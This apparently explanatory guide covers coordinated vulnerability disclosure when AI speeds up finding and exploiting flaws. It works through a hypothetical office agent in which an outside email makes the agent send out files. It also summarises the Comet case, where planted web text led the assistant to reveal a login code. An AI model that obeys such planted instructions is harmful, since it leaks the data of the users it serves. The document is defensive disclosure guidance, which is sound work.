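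The advisory apparently came out before users could install a fixed release in the normal way. Waiting a few hours or days, until the package was ready, would have done almost no harm and given users a chance to update first. Keeping the vulnerability secret for another month would have helped little, because the scanner arrived after the advisory and presumably would have followed it whenever it was published. For the office agent, the fixed packages should be available for download before the notice goes out.

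Flowise users had the opposite problem. Defenders had had more than six months to patch, Condon told SecurityWeek. A longer embargo in 2025 would not have helped an organisation that still hadn't updated by the following April, but a reminder or an automatic update might have. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in large organisations, so some of the office agent's users will be vulnerable in August whatever date the researcher chooses.

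Each case dates only the first attempt that one company's sensors caught, and the first attack may have come earlier. Both companies sell products that detect attacks. In broader data, the two cases appear to be opposite ends of the same distribution. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* reports that Householder and colleagues examined 75,807 CVEs and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. The median time to publication of an exploit was two days, but a minority appeared so late that the mean was 91 days.

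Clark believes that attacks within hours are becoming normal, but Lbath and colleagues have so far found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix or from disclosure to attack. They compared a decade of public records, including more than 300,000 CVEs and the timelines of about 1,400 coordinated disclosures. Their data are much broader than Sysdig's, so they are a better guide to what usually happens. However, if attackers can reach a flaw directly over the internet, the maintainers should plan for an attack within hours, because the harm from being wrong is so much greater.

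### Few exploited flaws and many unfixed ones

As far as anyone can tell, attackers never use most published flaws. Before Glasswing began, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws disclosed by the companies Mosk studied within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two thirds, because the companies disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not rise. The fall was concentrated in flaws that attackers were already using at the time of disclosure, which suggests that defenders were finding some flaws before attackers did.

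The publication date still matters for the other 98% or so, because nobody can be sure in advance which flaws will be exploited. An office-agent flaw that needs only an email is more likely to be exploited than one that requires a login and an unusual setting. In the formula, a low chance of exploitation reduces both *s* and *p*, so it makes the whole problem smaller without favouring either date.

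Many exploited flaws come under attack before a fix exists. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* cites a study by Charrier and Weiner of 138 flaws that were disclosed in 2023 and exploited. Attackers had used 97 of them (70%) as zero-days, before a patch was available. For these flaws, a long embargo did not protect users from the attackers who were already exploiting them.

AI is finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and that a growing share were of critical or high severity. Mosk cites Anthropic's report that its Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws within a month, most of them undisclosed at the time. Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects by November.

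A backlog can make it impossible to meet every disclosure deadline. Suppose the office agent's maintainers receive eight serious reports a month and can fix five. After six months, 18 reports are waiting, and the maintainers won't reach a new one at the back of the queue for more than three and a half months. With a 30-day deadline, they would miss the date for each new report unless they moved it to the front, which would make another report late.

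The queue might shrink by itself if AI eventually found most of the flaws in existing code. Lbath and colleagues describe the earlier evidence as unsettled, with no clear decline in flaws found in mature software generally but some decline in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits. Reports to small projects may rise before they fall. Mosk found that outside researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

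### The argument over shorter embargoes

Anthropic's case for cutting its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 is essentially that rediscovery of the same bug is becoming more common as models improve, and that fixes take less time. Its old policy assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that two people seldom found the same bug. Anthropic promises to send a patch or a temporary protection with each report where possible, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports.

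This argument is stronger on rediscovery than on the time to fix. Bagnall's experience supports the claim about rediscovery, although the November announcement gives no rate. But Lbath and colleagues found no general fall in the time to fix, and the backlog suggests that testing and reviewing a patch take longer than writing one. Anthropic is also relying on maintainers' time to solve a problem that its own models help create. Supplying a tested patch therefore makes a 30-day deadline much easier to meet.

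Red Hat, which distributes Linux and other open-source software to businesses, puts more weight on the people involved. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case in Spanish and adds that, after a flaw is discovered, experts still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, build a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves.

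Some of that work suffers when people hurry. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw, and the first repair of PHP2Shell was incomplete even after ten weeks. If Moussouris is right that AI-assisted researchers will bring many more multi-party disclosures, more cases will need careful coordination.

Fox and Anthropic differ more in tone than in how long they would wait. Red Hat's own disclosure policy prefers embargoes of less than 30 days. The main difference is what happens if there is no fix by day 30. Red Hat looks for a realistic date that everyone accepts, while Anthropic publishes unless the vendor is making progress and needs no more than 14 extra days. Anthropic's rule is better against a vendor that is stalling, but Red Hat's is better for a maintainer who is working honestly through a difficult repair. The calculation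 above suggests that a short, specific extension is usually worth giving.

Others would give up many embargoes altogether. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) told oss-security in April 2026 that his projects faced an endless stream of AI-assisted reports. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find a flaw that AI had found, which would make an embargo pointless. He also worried that AI companies might train on the private details that maintainers typed into their models, which could help other users find the same flaw. Clemens Lang went further in the same discussion, writing that "LLM-discovered vulnerabilities should be considered already publicly known" (quoted in Bagnall).

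Dahlman (2026), in *Re*, replied that the cost of finding the flaw matters. A small model on a home computer may have found one flaw, while another may have taken Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. Only the first is likely to be within reach of nearly everyone. He considered the training risk minor for these lists because they allow embargoes of at most 14 days, far less time than it takes to train a large model. He also argued that dropping the embargo interrupts maintainers more often without getting fixes written sooner.

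Dahlman's distinction is useful, and a discoverer can easily act on it by telling the vendor which model found the flaw, how long it ran and roughly what it cost. But the distinction holds only for a while. Lbath and colleagues found that openly available models took only months to match the leading systems' autonomy in discovering and confirming flaws, so the cost of finding a given flaw may fall just as quickly.

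Bagnall gives a different reason to keep coordinating. If AI can quickly turn a patch into an attack, it matters more that every distributor releases the fix at the same time, even if the flaw is no longer much of a secret. This supports a common release date more than a long embargo. Even a short embargo can leave time for a good deal of preparation. Space Rogue describes how a team at the security company Semgrep prepared detections, protections and customer notices with less than a day's warning.

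For volunteers, the main drawback of an embargo may be the extra work. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, writes that maintainers working in secret can't use their public code repository or automated tests, can't ask the community to review the fix, and have to remember who knows what about each flaw. He thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets one of the many steps. He praises the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, for handling low- and medium-severity reports like other bugs in their public tracker.

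Attackers can read the tracker too. Bressers, who calls his predictions speculation, accepts that a critical flaw left there for months might help them. But curl's policy keeps high and critical flaws private, and if attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, handling the minor ones in public may free enough time to fix the serious ones sooner. Shephard (2026), in *Re*, would use that time to shorten exposure and to remove whole classes of old weaknesses before anyone rediscovers them.

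The office agent's flaw is critical, so it would qualify for an embargo under curl's policy and probably under any of these views except Lang's. A 30-day window seems reasonable, with one extension of up to two weeks tied to a named result, such as a finished test. The maintainers could handle the agent's minor bugs in public and use the time saved to meet the deadline.

### When a threat-intelligence finding should override the date

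All these arguments rest on the assumption that nobody knows whether attackers have the flaw. Evidence of an attack changes *K* from an average over many possibilities into a count of real days. For the office agent, confirmed attacks on 12 January would bring publication forward to 19 January, and a team can use the formula to work out when earlier publication is right.

Suppose publishing on 12 January, with only instructions to disconnect the document store, would leave the average copy vulnerable for 15 days after publication. Waiting until 19 January, when the maintainers could have a stopgap update that requires approval before data leaves, would reduce that to nine days. Waiting for the full fix on 3 February would reduce it to eight. The table shows the expected harm per copy from 12 January onwards, depending on how much harm the secret attacks do each day compared with public ones.

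| Publication date | Secret attacks do 2% as much harm | 50% as much | 100% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January, instructions only | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 19 January, stopgap update | 9.1 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| 3 February, full fix | 8.4 | 19.0 | 30.0 |

If the attacks are few and narrow, the original date is still slightly better. If secret attacks do more than about 7% of the harm that public ones would, 19 January is better. Immediate publication is best only when the attacks are already nearly as harmful as anything publication could cause.

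In practice the researcher won't know which column of the table applies. If a team that can see 400 of the 40,000 organisations finds one victim, simple scaling suggests 100 victims in total, but the true number could easily be anywhere from three to more than 500. 19 January is therefore the safer choice, because it is never far from the best option in the table, while keeping 3 February could double the harm. Another reason to choose the earlier date, which averages leave out, is that the known victim, and any others like it, can't defend themselves against an attack that nobody has told them about.

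Mosk cites research showing that once someone detects an attack on an unknown flaw, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34. At least half of such flaws would therefore still have no patch when a seven-day deadline ran out, and users would depend heavily on the stopgap for protection. The maintainers should design a temporary restriction in the first week of any serious case, before they know whether they will need it.

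A leak can justify publishing earlier even without a confirmed attack. If someone posts enough detail for a stranger to find the flaw, *p* in effect already applies instead of *s*, and staying silent mainly keeps users uninformed.

A second honest report is weaker evidence, but it should still affect the timetable. Suppose the researcher initially thought daily rediscovery rates of 0.2% and 2% equally likely. If another person reported the same flaw within eight days, the higher rate would become about nine times as likely as the lower one. That is a good reason to refuse an open-ended extension and to ask the threat-intelligence team to search again, though not a reason to publish at once.

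A search that finds no sign of exploitation should rarely delay publication. In the PraisonAI case, according to Clark, requests that exploited the missing login looked the same as legitimate ones in the application's logs, so only monitoring network traffic could reveal them. A team that had searched only the application logs could have reported "no sign" while a scanner was working through its customers' servers.

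## Publishing the flaw and following it up

The embargo on the office agent's flaw ends at 14:00 UTC on 3 February. Four documents should then appear within minutes of each other.

| Document | Author | Main readers | What they need from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The maintainers | People who run the agent | Whether they are at risk and what to do |
| CVE record | The CNA | Security teams, through their scanning tools | The vulnerable versions and a link to the advisory |
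| Discoverer's account | The researcher | Other researchers and vendors of similar agents | What went wrong and how she found it |
| Detection rules | The threat-intelligence team | Analysts | What to look for in logs |

### Why the documents should appear together

If one document about a flaw is late, the people who rely on it may learn of the flaw after attackers do. Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents. At 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, its maintainers published an advisory about a flaw that let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the first attack to just under 20 hours later. The CVE record came out on 20 March, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities. A security team that followed only CVE records would have learned of the flaw about 37 hours after the attacks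 began.

A CVE record that appears before a fix causes a different problem. In April 2023, someone filed one for hyper, a web library for the Rust programming language, and surprised its maintainers. *Report on Surprise hyper CVE from 2023-04-11* (seanmonstar, 2023) describes how users received automatic warnings with no advice they could act on. The maintainers spent the day working out what the flaw probably was and had a fix the next morning. The flaw was minor, so the record caused more trouble than the flaw was likely to cause.

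Maintainers should also request a CVE number early. Willison (2026) quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, as saying that GitHub used to assign numbers in two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he has to release fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". At that speed, the office agent's maintainers would get a number between 25 January and 1 February if they asked on 4 January, only just in time.

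Detection rules also take preparation. For React2Shell, a serious flaw in the web framework React, Fastly tested its filter with Vercel, which develops the related framework Next.js, so that customers had protection on the day of disclosure. For another group of React and Next.js flaws, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* says the company had "minimal advance notice" and was still investigating which attacks it could block.

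The four authors can avoid contradicting each other by copying from one agreed fact sheet. The version numbers matter most, because a user who reads the wrong one may stop worrying while still vulnerable. The sheet should also give one severity score with the reasons for it, or both scores if the researcher and the maintainers can't agree. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, a notice about a web-server library, is a good model for giving credit. It lists the reporter, the developers of the fix, its reviewers and the coordinator by role, which leaves less room for argument about who did what.

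### What to publish at once

On the first day, users need to know whether the flaw affects them, how to protect themselves and how to check whether someone has already attacked them. The office agent's advisory could be this short:

> **An outside email could make the agent send out your files.** This critical flaw affects self-hosted releases 3.0 to 3.2 with default settings, and the attack needs no click. We fixed the hosted service on 9 January. Install release 3.3 or, if you can't do that today, disconnect the document store. To check for past attacks, save your logs from 1 September 2026 onwards and look for tasks in which the agent read an outside email, opened files nobody had asked for and then contacted a new address. There are no known attacks in the logs of 400 organisations, about 1% of those that use the agent. The next update is on 10 February, and full technical details follow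 on 5 March.

The instruction to save logs should be in the first notice because some organisations will delete the evidence within days.

### What to hold back, and the case against it

The researcher would keep the exact planted text and her test scripts private until 5 March, 30 days after the fix. Plushcap's *Fastly's Proactive Protection for React2Shell*, a summary of a Fastly post, reports that attempts to exploit React2Shell spiked after a proof of concept became public. Growing attention to the flaw may account for part of that rise, but it still provides some support for waiting.

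She should announce the date in advance. The security company watchTowr did so in January 2025 for a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software. It explained the flaw in *Exploitation Walkthrough and Techniques* and promised to hold back the proof of concept until 16 January, so defenders knew when attacks were likely to become easier.

Critics object that capable attackers don't need the proof of concept. In the Langflow case, they built working attacks from the advisory alone. The security firm Calif gave an AI agent Apple's notes on a set of fixed flaws and had it rebuild a working trigger. The agent also had access to both the old and new versions of the operating system, as any attacker would. After finding a flaw in several web servers, Calif published its proofs of concept because it thought any capable AI model could derive an attack from the public fixes.

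Waiting to publish an attack also hurts defenders, who can't easily test a fix without one. In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) used a public proof of concept to show that a supposedly fixed release was still vulnerable. That mistake might have lasted longer if the attack had stayed private.

Withholding the proof of concept probably hinders attackers less for the office agent than it did for the PHP flaws, where an attacker had to adapt the attack to each server's memory. The office agent's proof of concept is a few sentences of ordinary language, and anyone who reads the advisory can try writing their own. But the researcher's text works in 70% of runs, so publishing it would save a less skilled attacker some trial and error.

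She can meet most of the defenders' needs without publishing her working attack. A user can ask the agent to send a marked fake file to a new outside address. A vulnerable copy sends it immediately, while a fixed one asks for approval. This tests the safeguard without any planted text. Security companies that want to test their filters could request the text privately. If someone else publishes a working attack before 5 March, she has little reason to withhold hers.

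### The cohttp case

cohttp is a library that programs written in the OCaml language use to run web servers. In August 2026, its maintainers learned that it could let a visitor read files outside the folder a server's owner had chosen to share. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes putting the fix up for public review, which may have tipped off attackers within minutes.

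Most of these dates come from OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), with the CVE date from OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | OCaml's security team receives the report |
| 14 August | Madhavapeddy opens the fix for public review, and probes reach his web server about ten minutes later |
| 20 August | The maintainers release cohttp 6.3.0 with the fix |
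| 29 August | The CVE record appears, with a one-line description |

The fix was therefore public for six days before users could install a release containing it. After the CVE record appeared, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the package as vulnerable in every Debian release it covered.

Madhavapeddy concludes that automated watchers are monitoring public code. He may be right, but strangers constantly send similar requests to web servers, and he doesn't say how many his server received before the fix. If it normally received one matching request a day, the chance of seeing one in any given ten minutes would be 0.7%, and the timing would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. At one an hour, the chance would be 15%. Older logs could settle the question, as OffSeq's six weeks of records helped to do for PHP.

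His own experiment is stronger evidence. Before studying the fix, he pointed AI models at the affected code and told them roughly what kind of problem to look for. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent built a working attack on a local server in under a minute. He also cites a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%) when it had their descriptions and one (7%) when it did not. The models are old and the sample is small, but the gap shows how much a hint can help.

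Attackers watched public fixes even before AI agents could do it for them. In 2021, scanning for a flaw in the Apache web server began five days after the fix entered the public code and two days before the announcement, according to Duo's *Scanning Activity for Apache Flaw Began Before Public Disclosure*. If Madhavapeddy's inference is correct, the delay has fallen from days to minutes in at least some cases.

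### Fixing an open-source agent without giving the flaw away

Agent projects are especially prone to this problem. The fix for a prompt-injection flaw often adds an approval step or stops two tools from working together, and a reader can easily guess what the change is meant to prevent. If the office agent's maintainers opened their fix for review on 28 January, all 40,000 self-hosted copies would be exposed for six days to anyone who read it.

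A reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) lists Madhavapeddy's proposals as private development, continuous shipping and virtual patching (blocking an attack from outside the vulnerable program).

| Approach | Benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in private | No public clue until users can install the fix | Fewer reviewers and more work for maintainers |
| Release continuously | Hours between the public fix and the release, where cohttp took six days | Users have to update all the time |
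| Protect users before the patch | Some safety while they wait | The protection may reveal the flaw or miss attacks |

Fixing cohttp privately would have closed the six-day gap. Madhavapeddy sensibly wanted more people to look at the fix, but the advisory credits only four reviewers, including him. He could probably have invited the other three to a private copy of the code. Larger projects may find private fixing harder. Stanley, whose projects already limit embargoes to 90 days, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" under the number of reports.

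Maintainers who work in private also have to be careful about announcing that a fix is coming. In May 2026, the developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs untrusted code in isolation, discussed replacing their public announcements of upcoming security releases with a private list for anyone with a plausible production use (Bytecode Alliance, 2026). The office agent's maintainers should avoid a public post saying "critical update on Wednesday", given how little Chainguard needed to find the PHP flaw.

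Continuous release suits software that updates itself. Madhavapeddy notes that Google can deliver Chrome fixes directly to users, but OCaml's maintainers cannot. Many agent projects release daily, but an organisation that hosts its own agent may test each version before installing it, or deliberately stay on an old one.

Some maintainers who release immediately also say less about what they fixed. In the discussion that Stanley started, Willy Tarreau wrote that he now removes unneeded details from the notes on his code changes, merges the fix and issues a release. Yves-Alexis Perez, a Debian developer, replied that this also hides security-relevant changes from people who need to find them. Perez has the stronger argument when attackers have AI models that can read the code itself, because a distributor choosing which of 50 changes to copy into an older release relies more on the notes than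 those attackers do.

Protecting users before the patch works well when an attack has a recognisable form, although Cloudflare said its filter could not block several of the React and Next.js flaws. Filters are even less effective against planted text, so the best early protection for an agent is usually to restrict a tool. An update that requires approval before the agent sends files out would protect users, but it would also hint to attackers where the flaw is.

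For the office agent, the maintainers should fix the flaw in private and publish the code, the packages and the advisory together.

### Watching for attacks and correcting the advisory

The threat-intelligence team's work continues after publication. Within hours of the Langflow advisory, Sysdig set up decoys running vulnerable copies of Langflow in several regions. Over 48 hours, the decoys recorded attacks from six IP addresses, and some attackers collected passwords and keys. Because the decoys ran the real software, they could record successful attacks, unlike OffSeq's PHP decoys.

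Sysdig's existing detection rules also covered the attackers' behaviour, such as reading password files and contacting a known testing service, although none was written for this flaw. Sysdig sells these rules, but detecting behaviour is a sound approach and fits agents well. A rule that detects the office agent sending an unrequested file to a new address will still work after an attacker rewrites the email.

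Advisories sometimes need correcting. On 26 March, nine days after Langflow's advisory, Engelberg and Ouzan of the security company JFrog reported that release 1.8.2, which public sources described as fixed, was still vulnerable. They had tested the standard package and the official container image. The fix was in release 1.9.0, which was not yet out. The maintainers quickly corrected the list of affected versions, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) shows an update on the same day. Penligent, a security vendor, gives 14 April as the release date of 1.9.0. Users therefore had no packaged fix for four weeks after the advisory, and those who had installed 1.8.2 may have thought they were safe for part of that time.

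The office agent's maintainers should send a correction through every channel they used for the original notice, because editing a version number in a database won't reach people who have already updated. The correction should give the date, what changed and who has to act again. They should also ask the CNA to update the CVE record. If no fix exists yet, the correction should start with the workaround. The researcher should update her own write-up too, as Zenity offers to do when a vendor releases a fix after publication.

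### Retesting a fix for prompt injection

Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity, is a well-documented example of an agent whose first fix was incomplete. Its assistant could read pages and act in the user's logged-in accounts. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed that planted text on a web page could make the assistant reveal a one-time login code from the user's email, which was enough to take over the user's Perplexity account. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and they published a dated account of how they handled the flaw:

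| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave reports the flaw to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and deploys a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave retests, finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives one week's notice of publication |
| 13 August | A final test suggests that the flaw is gone |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |
| After publication | Further tests show that similar attacks still work, and Brave reports them again |

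Brave's quick retest, the day after the first fix, was useful. Its final test was less successful, and Brave then published a demonstration of an attack that Perplexity had not fully stopped. Chaikin and Sahib added a note about this to the end of their timeline, but a correction at the top would have been easier to notice.

According to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*, Brave found in October that text in screenshots could also carry instructions. Perplexity had hired the security company Trail of Bits before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

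A tester who repeats the same attack a hundred times learns little about other wordings. Suppose a fix stops 90% of the wordings an attacker might try. A tester who tries one wording has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. With ten different wordings the chance falls to 35% (0.9^10), and with 30 to 4%. Real attackers look for wordings that work, so some doubt would remain even if all 30 attacks failed.

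Testers should also vary where the text appears, for example in an attachment, a calendar invitation or an image. They should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, because a new model may follow text that the old one ignored.

A fix that restricts a tool is much easier to check. The maintainers can call the tool directly and confirm that it won't send a file without approval. The result should be the same every time, whatever the email contains. They still need to test other ways data could leak, such as through a web address that contains the stolen data.

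### The publication plan for the office agent

This plan assumes that nobody finds evidence of an attack before publication. The maintainers name two people who can each carry out the 3 February steps alone.

| When | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Maintainers | Request a CVE number and start the fix in a private copy of the code |
| 9 January | Maintainers | Fix the hosted service and save its logs |
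| 19 January | Maintainers | Finish the stopgap update and keep it ready |
| 20–23 January | Researcher | Test the full fix with 30 wordings and several kinds of input |
| 24 January | Maintainers | Send the fix to the hosting company |
| 31 January | All parties | Agree on the fact sheet, and have the maintainers tell the mail-filtering company and the Linux volunteers |
| 2 February | Threat-intelligence team | Search again for attacks |
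| 3 February, 14:00 UTC | Maintainers | Release the code and packages, and check that the download works |
| 3 February, 14:10 UTC | All parties and the CNA | Publish the advisory, CVE record, short account and detection rules |
| 4 February | Threat-intelligence team | Report any attacks from the first day |
| 10 February | Researcher and maintainers | Retest, then update the advisory even if nothing has changed |
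| 5 March | Researcher | Publish the planted text and full account |
| 3 May | Maintainers | Estimate how many copies are still vulnerable and send a reminder |

If details leak before 3 February, the maintainers and the researcher decide within 24 hours whether to release the stopgap with a short notice. If the tests in late January fail, they delay sending the fix to the hosting company and tell it why as soon as they can.

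### Signs that a disclosure has gone wrong

- Requests that match the flaw appear before publication, and the participants' own tests don't explain them.
- Nobody can list everyone who knows. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, argues that so many vendors depend on the Linux kernel that a fully coordinated release is impossible, and uses the failed embargo on the "Dirty Frag" flaw as an example.
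- A CVE record or automatic alert goes out while the maintainers still have no advice to give.
- The advisory, the CVE record and the package site disagree about which release is safe.
- The vendor has tested its fix only against the discoverer's original text.
- The vendor rejects a report without explaining what it tested. PPC Land describes an allegation that Perplexity marked reports of another Comet attack as "not applicable".
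- Weeks after the release, distributors still supply the vulnerable version. The maintainers should contact them directly, since a distributor may have missed the notice.
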